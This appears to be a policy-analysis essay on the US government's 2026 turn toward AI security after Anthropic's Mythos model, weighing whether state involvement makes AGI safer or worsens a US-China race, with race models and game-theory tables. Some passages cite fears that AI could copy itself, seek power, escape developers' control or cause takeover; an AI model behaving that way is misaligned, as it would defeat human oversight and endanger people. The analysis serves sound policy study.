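Trump launched the promised force on October 4 as the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The leaders of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research office and the federal personnel office are vice chairs, and the force reports to Trump and Wiles. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter gives it 120 days to write a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. Under the charter, the force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts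 to get around their models' safeguards.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted the charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The last is close to the danger Trump had called a hoax a month earlier. Sacks joined these advisers after leaving the White House, so he may help write the study.

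The force is on the second rung of the ladder of priority. If the 120 days run from the announcement, its report is due on February 1, 2027, a day after the report that section 1535 requires from the Pentagon's steering committee.

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

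### Five explanations

Analysts and officials could credit this change to what the models did, a few trusted people around Trump, company briefings, years of think tank work, or pressure from voters and conservatives.

Mythos's capabilities best explain the timing. The administration rejected arguments for testing models throughout 2025, then began to change its mind within weeks of learning about Mythos. Those capabilities also explain why the June order is almost entirely about hacking. But Trump made opposite decisions on May 21 and June 2, though the models had not changed in between. Kahn also notes that the government paid less attention to who could use GPT-5.5 than to who could use Mythos, though the two were almost equally capable. If officials had been responding only to capability, they would have treated the two models alike.

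The influence of trusted insiders explains those two weeks much better. Sacks persuaded Trump to drop the order, and Wiles and Bessent persuaded him to sign it. Bessent was a useful advocate because banks and infrastructure companies trusted him as "a sober actor", according to a source quoted in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). However, insider influence doesn't explain why Wiles and Bessent came to want the order, since both had held the same jobs throughout 2025 without visibly trying to get models tested.

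Company briefings may fill part of this gap. Anthropic told officials about Mythos early and described effects on banks and infrastructure that a treasury secretary would care about. The June order directs agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", which is almost the list that had worried Vance on the call. This is good evidence that the spring briefings influenced the text, although news reports don't say who gave the one that alarmed Vance. But companies lobbied on both sides in May, so their access to Trump alone cannot explain the result.

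Anthropic also got a very different reception in September than in April. In April it had described flaws the government could check, and the NSA was soon using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products. Amodei's September essay was partly a forecast, which nobody could check in the same way. The difference fits the Cold War pattern, in which warnings were more accurate when officials could test them, and suggests that testable warnings are also easier to believe. But Amodei also wanted the whole industry to slow down, a bigger request than Anthropic's April request for help with defense, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence or the request made the difference.

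The argument that think tanks changed the US position rests on what was in place before Mythos appeared. House Science Committee (2026) papers from January show that CAISI, which began as Biden's AI Safety Institute, was already responsible for testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had asked the White House to see that companies were told which security incidents they must always report, and the new task force is now studying a similar requirement. The institute also helped hold a forum on AGI and national security in the Capitol in September 2025, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026).

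This passes the timing test but does less well on the others. Incident reporting is a common idea in cybersecurity, and anyone could have thought of it after the summer's break-ins. Under Kingdon's theory, think tanks would get credit for having a proposal ready when the window opened, which is plausible for testing before release. Even then, the administration had thrown out the Biden version and needed a shock to return to it. Think tanks and companies are also hard to separate. One of Carlini's co-authors is a Ben Buchanan, apparently the former CSET scholar who advised Biden on AI.

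Public pressure can't explain the shift in April, because officials were alarmed before most people had heard of Mythos. In December 2025, Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* described anger at data centers and technology companies, but the White House still opposed regulation. In the week of May 21, more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release, but he shelved the order. The next day, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted such testing, though the institute has a stake in the result. The public's main worries were jobs, children and data centers, none of which the order addresses.

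Voter pressure is a more convincing explanation for the changes in the autumn. The accord and the task force came within five weeks of the midterm elections, when data centers were a campaign issue and Trump's "hoax" posts had drawn wide attention. His firmest statement against regulation in November came after the vote. But the break-ins and the executives' warnings came in the same period, so the changes can't be attributed to the elections alone.

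There is strong evidence that a demonstrated ability to hack started the change and that Wiles and Bessent got the order signed. There is moderate evidence that Anthropic's briefings made the government act sooner than it would have after reading about Mythos in the news, that voters influenced the autumn measures, and that earlier analysts influenced the form of the policy. There is only weak evidence that think tanks changed the administration's mind.

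### What officials said they believed

Vance expressed a narrow form of the hazard belief on the April call. He feared what attackers could do with a model, not what a model might do on its own. Clayton told senators at his confirmation hearing that AI was "both an opportunity and a threat", according to CNN (2026), and he has since emphasized the risk of not being first. The clearest official language about losing control of AI is in the accord's promise on hacking and the science advisers' third subject, and neither is binding.

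The tool belief was behind much of the government's interest in Mythos. An administration official presented the danger of AI-assisted hacking as a reason to buy the AI, telling Axios that the Energy Department wanted Anthropic's model because it was "worried about the Chinese attacking the energy grid."

Trump has mostly expressed the asset belief. When he shelved the order in May, refused to "stifle" AI in September and set a limit on guardrails in November, his reasons were all about staying ahead. NSPM-11 promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

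Anthropic had encouraged this belief too. In its April announcement, it said the new hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". An official could accept everything the company said about the danger and conclude that the country had to go faster.

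## The case that security attention makes AGI safer

Supporters of security attention can accept that some officials will react this way and still think the attention worthwhile, because they believe only a state can provide certain protections. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI companies cannot protect their model weights from foreign intelligence services.
2. The companies lack the legal authority and the secret knowledge to test for some dangers.
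3. Fewer groups with dangerous systems means fewer chances of disaster, and governments can limit the number.
4. Only governments can make agreements with rival states and check that the rivals keep them.
5. Governments will do these things only once they see a security stake.

The first four premises describe ways a government could make AGI safer. The fifth explains why the argument is about security attention rather than regulation in general.

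### Protecting model weights

RAND's scale for how well a company protects its model weights has five levels. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level three or slightly below. A company at that level can fend off ordinary hackers but not a skilled foreign intelligence service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had admitted as much in an August risk report and said that no leading developer was secure enough. A thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards.

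Opponents can answer that the companies could do better and have chosen not to, because strong security slows research. Capacity Media's *OpenAI tightens security after DeepSeek copy claims* describes how OpenAI moved important technology onto offline computers in 2025 without any government order. An Anthropic spokesperson said in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". An ordinary regulator could impose such a requirement, which would also remove much of the companies' excuse, since a careful company would no longer fall behind a careless domestic rival.

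But a rule can't give a company the classified information about which foreign intelligence services are targeting its models and how. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, wants the government to share that information. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND research that found companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help.

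The premise is therefore well supported, but government help does not guarantee security. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, and in 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. In June 2026 NSPM-11 directed security agencies to help willing companies protect their models, but in December both companies were still at or below level three. Nobody has publicly identified a theft that this help prevented.

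### Testing for dangers that involve secrets

US law makes most information about nuclear weapon design secret, so a company can't lawfully gather what it would need to check whether its model gives correct advice on building a bomb. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models for this danger in 2024. The next year it helped the company build a filter that detects worrying questions about nuclear technology. The government's secret knowledge helped here, but this work began before US policy changed in 2026.

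The premise is weaker for the danger most specific to AGI, that a system escapes its developers' control. Outside researchers can study this danger without state secrets if companies give them access. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to companies' internal systems in December 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

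A discovery in cryptography is the best test of the premise since the US shift. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods secret.

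Three days earlier the NSA had urged operators of military and intelligence systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. The NSA wanted operators to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but foreign services are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Some early reports, such as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, linked the NSA's warning to papers Anthropic had just published on the post-quantum standards, but the companies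 say the weaknesses are unrelated to those papers.

The companies found this danger without the government's help, which counts against the premise as stated. But they lacked the authority to make anyone else change their encryption and the knowledge of which secret systems depended on it. The NSA had both, at least for military and intelligence systems. It also had a conflict of interest, because it both protects American codes and breaks other countries' codes, and it could have kept quiet and used the weaknesses itself. It urged people to fix them, although outsiders can't tell whether it used them first.

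Civilian agencies had prepared much of the solution. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, joined the NSA in 2023 in urging organizations to prepare for quantum computers (NSA, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2023), and published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. In June 2026 the White House told civilian agencies to plan their own migration (*Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare reported that post-quantum encryption already protected 73% of the human traffic reaching its network (Coin Insider, *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*). The companies' secret warning probably sped up a change that was well under way.

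The two companies now hold methods for attacking widely used cryptography, and according to assessments reported that same week, neither can reliably keep out a foreign intelligence service. They say they have tightened security around their most capable models and restricted access to the findings. If these measures fail, a thief would get the methods before many users had changed their encryption.

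### Fewer dangerous projects

In March 2025 a writer on AI alignment defended the third premise, arguing that governments will probably not act on the danger of AGI out of moral duty, but they will recognize AGI as a route to power. They will then want to control it and keep others from getting it. If fewer groups have AGI, there are fewer chances that someone deploys a system they can't control or orders a controllable one to attack.

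The writer expected existing laws, such as export controls on military technology, to give the US government enough power. Officials might start by quietly visiting the leading companies and asking to follow their progress, with an implied threat of legal action. The writer claimed no expertise in law but was largely right. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models without needing a new law.

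The risk of catastrophe depends partly on how many AGI projects there are. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With two projects it falls to about 10%. But if those two belong to rival governments and cut corners to win, each might become more dangerous. If each had a 23% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would again be about 40%. Reducing the number of projects also helps much less if their risks aren't independent. For example, if all ten rely on the same flawed method of controlling AI, they may all fail together.

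The writer shared the worry about a race between governments, and also feared that control of AGI could give dangerous people too much power. The essay concluded that nobody knew whether governments would take control in time, or whether it would be good if they did. It described government control as possibly the best of several bad options, and called for careful analysis before people who worry about AGI tried to bring it about. It also treated telling governments how powerful a controlled AGI would be as a separate project from warning them about an uncontrolled one. The writer expected the first message, which encourages the asset belief, to move governments, rather than the second, which encourages the hazard belief.

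A more practical objection is that a government can close projects only on its own territory. US officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of narrowing the gap quickly by training their models on the output of American ones, which Beijing denies (The Business Times, *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*). The essay's answer was that the United States and China could together keep AGI from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well. In May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol with a similar aim, to keep AI models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*).

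The writer acknowledges, though, that governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, did moderately well with missiles, and failed with cryptography. A trained model is more like cryptography because it is a file. The chips and power that developers need to train a new one are easier to control.

### What a government project would need

If a government reduced the number of projects to one, everything would depend on how that project behaved. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US should centralize AGI development, but interviewed experts on how to make such a project less dangerous and proposed seven safety features:

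- **Reporting.** Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list. Staff can also object anonymously through a representative.
- **Pauses.** Development stops when a model crosses a defined risk threshold. Technical staff can start an emergency pause, as well as leaders.
- **A board.** Technical experts with legal authority from Congress approve or reject the training of new models.
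- **Audits.** Internal auditors check how the project handles risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- **Geopolitics.** A division tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises, such as the theft of weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **Verification.** A team develops ways to check whether countries are keeping to a future agreement, for example through controls built into chips.
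- **Limits on automated research.** The board decides how far AI may take over the project's own research.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that US intelligence set up in the late 1950s. In its first year, the system cut the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The Manhattan Project lacked such features. Once the Allies knew that Germany had no bomb, no rule required anyone to decide whether the work should go on. A board with a veto would have had to consider the question, though it might still have voted to continue.

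The hardest condition to meet is that leaders stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if they learn they can't do it safely. The pauses and the board both depend on this. As Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, the US would probably start such a project to beat its adversaries, and a government that centralizes AGI because it fears a rival will be reluctant to let a panel of scientists stop the work. Congress would probably have to give the board its powers at the start, before the project had a lead to protect.

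Most of these features don't require centralization. A law could make private companies report dangerous abilities, pause at set thresholds and accept audits. The argument for state control therefore depends on what else a government could do, mainly in security and diplomacy.

### The talks with China

A company can promise to slow down, but it can't bind a foreign competitor or send inspectors into that competitor's data centers. The first half of the fourth premise, that only governments can make agreements with rival states, is therefore hard to dispute, though the second half, about checking compliance, is more open to question.

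Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua confirmed in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Talks on a shared framework for advanced models were then on hold while the Trump administration settled its domestic policy. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that once Trump had signed the June order, Bessent could explore a cross-border version of it with China.

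By early December the talks had produced an incident channel, a dialogue and an unwritten understanding. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and to hold regular exchanges on risks and benefits. The White House gave no date for the channel to open and left unclear which incidents it would cover and what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI.

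In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This is the closest the talks have come to a cross-border version of the June order. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. China's official news agency reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

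Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit its AI development or announced a way to check on the other. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's Foreign Ministry called US technology leaders' appeals for a slower pace "fear-mongering". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

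The 2026 shift was also only part of the reason for the talks. US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, under Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. The June order may have removed an obstacle, but Trump signed it after he and Xi had agreed to talk.

One objection is that the two sides see the talks differently. Bessent said in May that they were possible because the United States was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls anyway. If each government thinks the other is negotiating out of weakness, neither has much reason to accept limits.

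Supporters can reply that modest agreements sometimes come first. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, and it was useful in the meantime. But by 1972 satellites could count missile silos, and nobody has an equivalent way to monitor AI training. Until something like the verification team's work succeeds, governments can make agreements about AGI but can't be confident that rivals are keeping them.

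### Whether governments need a security reason

The Trump administration's reversal after Claude Mythos supports the fifth premise, but the premise describes the current US administration better than governments in general. Other governments have acted for different reasons. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but the EU adopted it mainly as a law on products. The California and New York laws are further examples.

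A civilian regulator could therefore provide some of the benefits that supporters expect from security attention.

| Benefit | Status in December 2026 | Could a civilian regulator provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies warn the government early about dangerous discoveries | Observed, with Mythos and with cryptography | Largely, if it could keep secrets |
| Secret tests of dangerous abilities | Observed for nuclear knowledge since 2024; no public results from the June order's hacking test | Only with access to classified information |
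| Better protection of model weights | Expected | It could set and enforce rules, but not supply intelligence on foreign spies |
| Fewer dangerous projects | Expected; the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models was temporary | Yes, through licensing, but only at home |
| A channel to China for AI incidents | Agreed, with no known use | No, but diplomats could run it without the security agencies |
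| Limits on AGI that rivals can verify | Expected | It could inspect companies at home, but a treaty and foreign intelligence would still be necessary |

A civilian regulator can have access to secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses private reactors in the United States, has staff with security clearances. It requires power companies to defend their plants against a specified kind of attack and keeps the details secret. But its rules don't require companies to protect reactors against an attack by an enemy state, because the commission considers that the government's job. A similar division of responsibility for AI would let a regulator set security standards for developers, while intelligence agencies warned developers about foreign intelligence services and tried to stop attacks that no company could.

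## The case that security attention worsens an international race

Critics of security attention worry about how other countries will respond to it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Security agencies treat AGI as a contest with a foreign rival.
2. The measures they take to win the contest, or to protect themselves, alarm the rival.
3. The rival speeds up its own work.
4. Both sides gain speed by taking less care, so a disaster becomes more likely.

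NSPM-11 and Trump's reason for postponing the June order are both about staying ahead, and they support the first step fairly well. The other steps depend on what rivals do and on how haste affects safety.

### The security dilemma

The second and third steps describe a security dilemma, in which measures one state takes for its own safety make other states feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and when states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. For example, neighbors can ignore a fortress because it can't be used to invade them, but they can't be sure whether tanks are meant to guard a border or cross it.

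Like the tank, AI can be used for attack or defence, and a rival can't easily tell which is intended. The NSA has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products, and an observer in Beijing can't tell whether the agency means to fix them or exploit them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also points out that states can count planes and missiles, but assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. As a result, two states could each believe they were about to lose.

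The belief that AGI is a strategic asset adds time pressure, because a state that holds it will think it too dangerous to wait until a rival's intentions are clear. The United States has twice overestimated a rival's weapons program while building its own, first Germany's atomic bomb program and later the Soviet missile program, during the supposed "missile gap."

### A model of the race

The fourth step, from speed to carelessness, has a simple mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

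- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When it is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

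The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε without any benefit. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, (ε/µ) × *s* × *e* = ε/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). If this is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

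With µ = 1.5, maximum enmity and two teams, each team chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams, safety falls to 1.5/5 = 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 1.5 they give these risks:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
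|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger because each team then has less chance of winning, and so less to lose by being reckless. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because the winner of a larger field is then likely to be a strong team, and strong teams take fewer risks. Greater enmity also raises the danger because it makes losing worse.

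Less obviously, knowing how capable teams are can make them less careful. A team that learns it is weak will take bigger risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and very little if the second team is close behind.

Security attention could change all three of these inputs. A government might merge companies into one project, reducing the number of teams. It might also increase enmity by presenting AGI as a national contest, and its spies would find out more about rivals. Suppose five companies with an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of anyone's capability became two national projects with an enmity of 1 and full knowledge. The risk would rise from 40% to 52%, even with fewer teams. If the five companies already knew everyone's capability, the same change would lower the risk slightly, from 54% to 52%. AI companies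 publish a lot about what their models can do, so the second comparison is probably closer to reality.

Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real AI developers, so these percentages only illustrate how the model works. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes every team has the same enmity, treats knowledge as either perfect or absent, and covers only the final outcome of the race. It also leaves out most of what governments do. The teams can't negotiate, inspect each other, steal a model, attack a data center or drop out. Safety always slows a team down in the model, although a developer whose AI reliably did what people wanted might attract more customers and money.

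In a later race model from RAND, each side chooses whether to speed up, weighing what it thinks it would gain by being first against the risks it sees. In such a model, a government could race or hold back depending on what its advisers tell it about the danger.

### How China has responded

China is the main test of whether rivals speed up. In July 2017 its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The best-known explanation is the victory of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* that the match deeply affected Chinese politicians. AlphaGo also beat the top Chinese player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but officials were already well into drafting the plan by then.

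US government documents probably had an effect too. Analysts noticed that parts of the plan resembled White House reports on AI from October 2016, and Chinese military writers were following the Pentagon's efforts to use AI to keep its lead in weapons. But the White House reports were mostly civilian, and one of them dismissed worries about superintelligence. There is moderate evidence that US activity made China act sooner, but only weak evidence that US security attention to AGI did, because there was almost no such attention. China also had its own economic reasons to want a strong AI industry.

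The chip controls of October 2022 are a better test because they were a security measure aimed at China. In 2023 China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips. In May 2024 it set up its third and largest state fund for the chip industry, worth about $47 billion. China had been subsidizing chips since well before 2022, but the controls gave it a much stronger reason to. They also made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips, not money. So the controls sped up China's effort to make its own chips while slowing its work on frontier models, at least at first.

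China has shown little sign of starting its own "Manhattan Project" in response to the US commission's 2024 call for one. Its main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", set targets for using AI throughout the economy. RAND's Michael Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. However, Congress never funded the US project, so China had only a proposal to react to. China might also have a secret program, though a large one would be hard to hide.

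#### Responses to US words and to US models

In September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower or more cautious AI development, Chinese state media treated the appeals as hostile. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a *China Daily* editorial that called the appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". An article from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that US talk of existential risk makes American companies look like essential partners in controlling AI. These responses to calls for restraint suggest that Chinese commentators already see US statements about AI as competitive moves.

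Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, took the warnings as a sign that Chinese AI was behind. He wondered whether it was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk US companies were debating, and said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel that risk too, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). He also called for balance, and his remark isn't state policy. But it shows that rivals can also take a warning about a model as evidence of how good the model is.

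Chinese security officials have reacted more directly to the models themselves. According to NDTV's *Explained*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that same month that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. The security dilemma predicts this reaction, but Anthropic built Mythos for commercial reasons before the White House took much interest, so the model would have alarmed Chen even if US security agencies had ignored it. Critics can blame US security attention only for what it adds, such as faster development, secrecy or the use of these models against China.

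#### The Qiushi essay

Chinese officials have also worried about loss of control since before the US shift. In September 2024, a safety framework written under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, and the 2026 version said that AI was already showing a self-accelerating trend. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (February 2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety first, though a note said the views weren't necessarily the newspaper's.

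In November 2026 a much more authoritative publication, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, ran an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026), cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions against reading the essay as a change of policy and notes that it doesn't call for slowing down.

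The essay counts against the simple version of the race argument, which says that a rival that pays more attention to AGI will only go faster. The belief that AGI is hazardous seems to be gaining ground in China after a year in which US officials and companies talked much more about AI's dangers, though the earlier frameworks show that the belief is older than that. But officials in both Beijing and Washington can accept the hazard and still race.

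There is strong evidence that China responds to impressive US models and to measures that directly hurt its industry, but so far only weak evidence that US security talk about AGI has made China pursue AGI faster.

### Arguments against racing

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it dangerous. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. A rival would then see a US project as a threat to its existence and might attack it before it was finished. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only in one of three ways:

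- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would do. But then they aren't racing, and the US has no reason to race them.
- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely, because rivals could monitor its energy use, buildings, supplies and researchers.
- Its rivals think they might still win. But then the race is close, and the US has no lead to spend on safety.

The third point is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, because a lead big enough to leave time for safety work might also be big enough to provoke an attack.

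The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. A system that can defeat any army is very bad to lose control of. For the advantage to be decisive, AI would also have to improve so quickly that nobody could catch up, which would leave researchers little time to develop new ways of controlling it. (The paper's third danger is to democracy in the winning country.)

Whether states can avoid a race depends on which game they are playing. In the table below, higher numbers are better for the state making the choice. The first column is Katzke and Futerman's example. The other two come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which starts with the game as supporters of racing see it and then revises it.

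| Outcome for a state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Revised game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. In a trust dilemma, a state prefers to hold back if its rival does too. With the numbers in the first column, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. The problem is then a lack of trust, which inspections could help to solve.

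Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make two changes to get from the second column to the third. They reduce the value of both sides racing because a race raises several risks, including AI takeover, misuse by whoever controls AGI, and preventive war. They also reduce the value of racing alone because a lead may not bring dominance. A rival could steal the model or sabotage the project, or the lead could be too small.

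In the third column, racing gives the same result as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and a better one if the rival races (1 against 0). The case for holding back therefore relies on a further claim in the paper, that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. With these numbers, holding back is better only if it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. The paper says that only the order of the numbers matters, and that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for restraint. Even so, much depends on how far the United States can influence China's choice.

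Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't appear to be racing toward superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that US-linked actors were almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the story that it is. They then set out three risks of starting a real race: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI.

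They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that war would follow. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over data centers that look harmless. But this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and both countries' dependence on chips from Taiwan adds to the danger.

They also recommend sharing safety research with rivals, since no state wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a reliable way to control AI could help a rival field a working AGI, while those devices didn't make Soviet bombs more powerful.

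### Whether the race already exists

Supporters of security attention can reply that AI companies are racing anyway. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to fully train itself. If this is a race, officials don't slow it down by ignoring it.

The reply is right about companies, but a race between states could be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers published the weights of many leading models. A government that put winning above everything else would probably change all of this. Companies also have to earn money, avoid lawsuits and obey domestic rules, but a state can relax those limits in the name of security.

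Another reply is that falling behind is worse than racing. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a rational government could reach this conclusion. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it doesn't build superintelligence, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will then build it. The physicists who feared a German bomb reasoned in much the same way.

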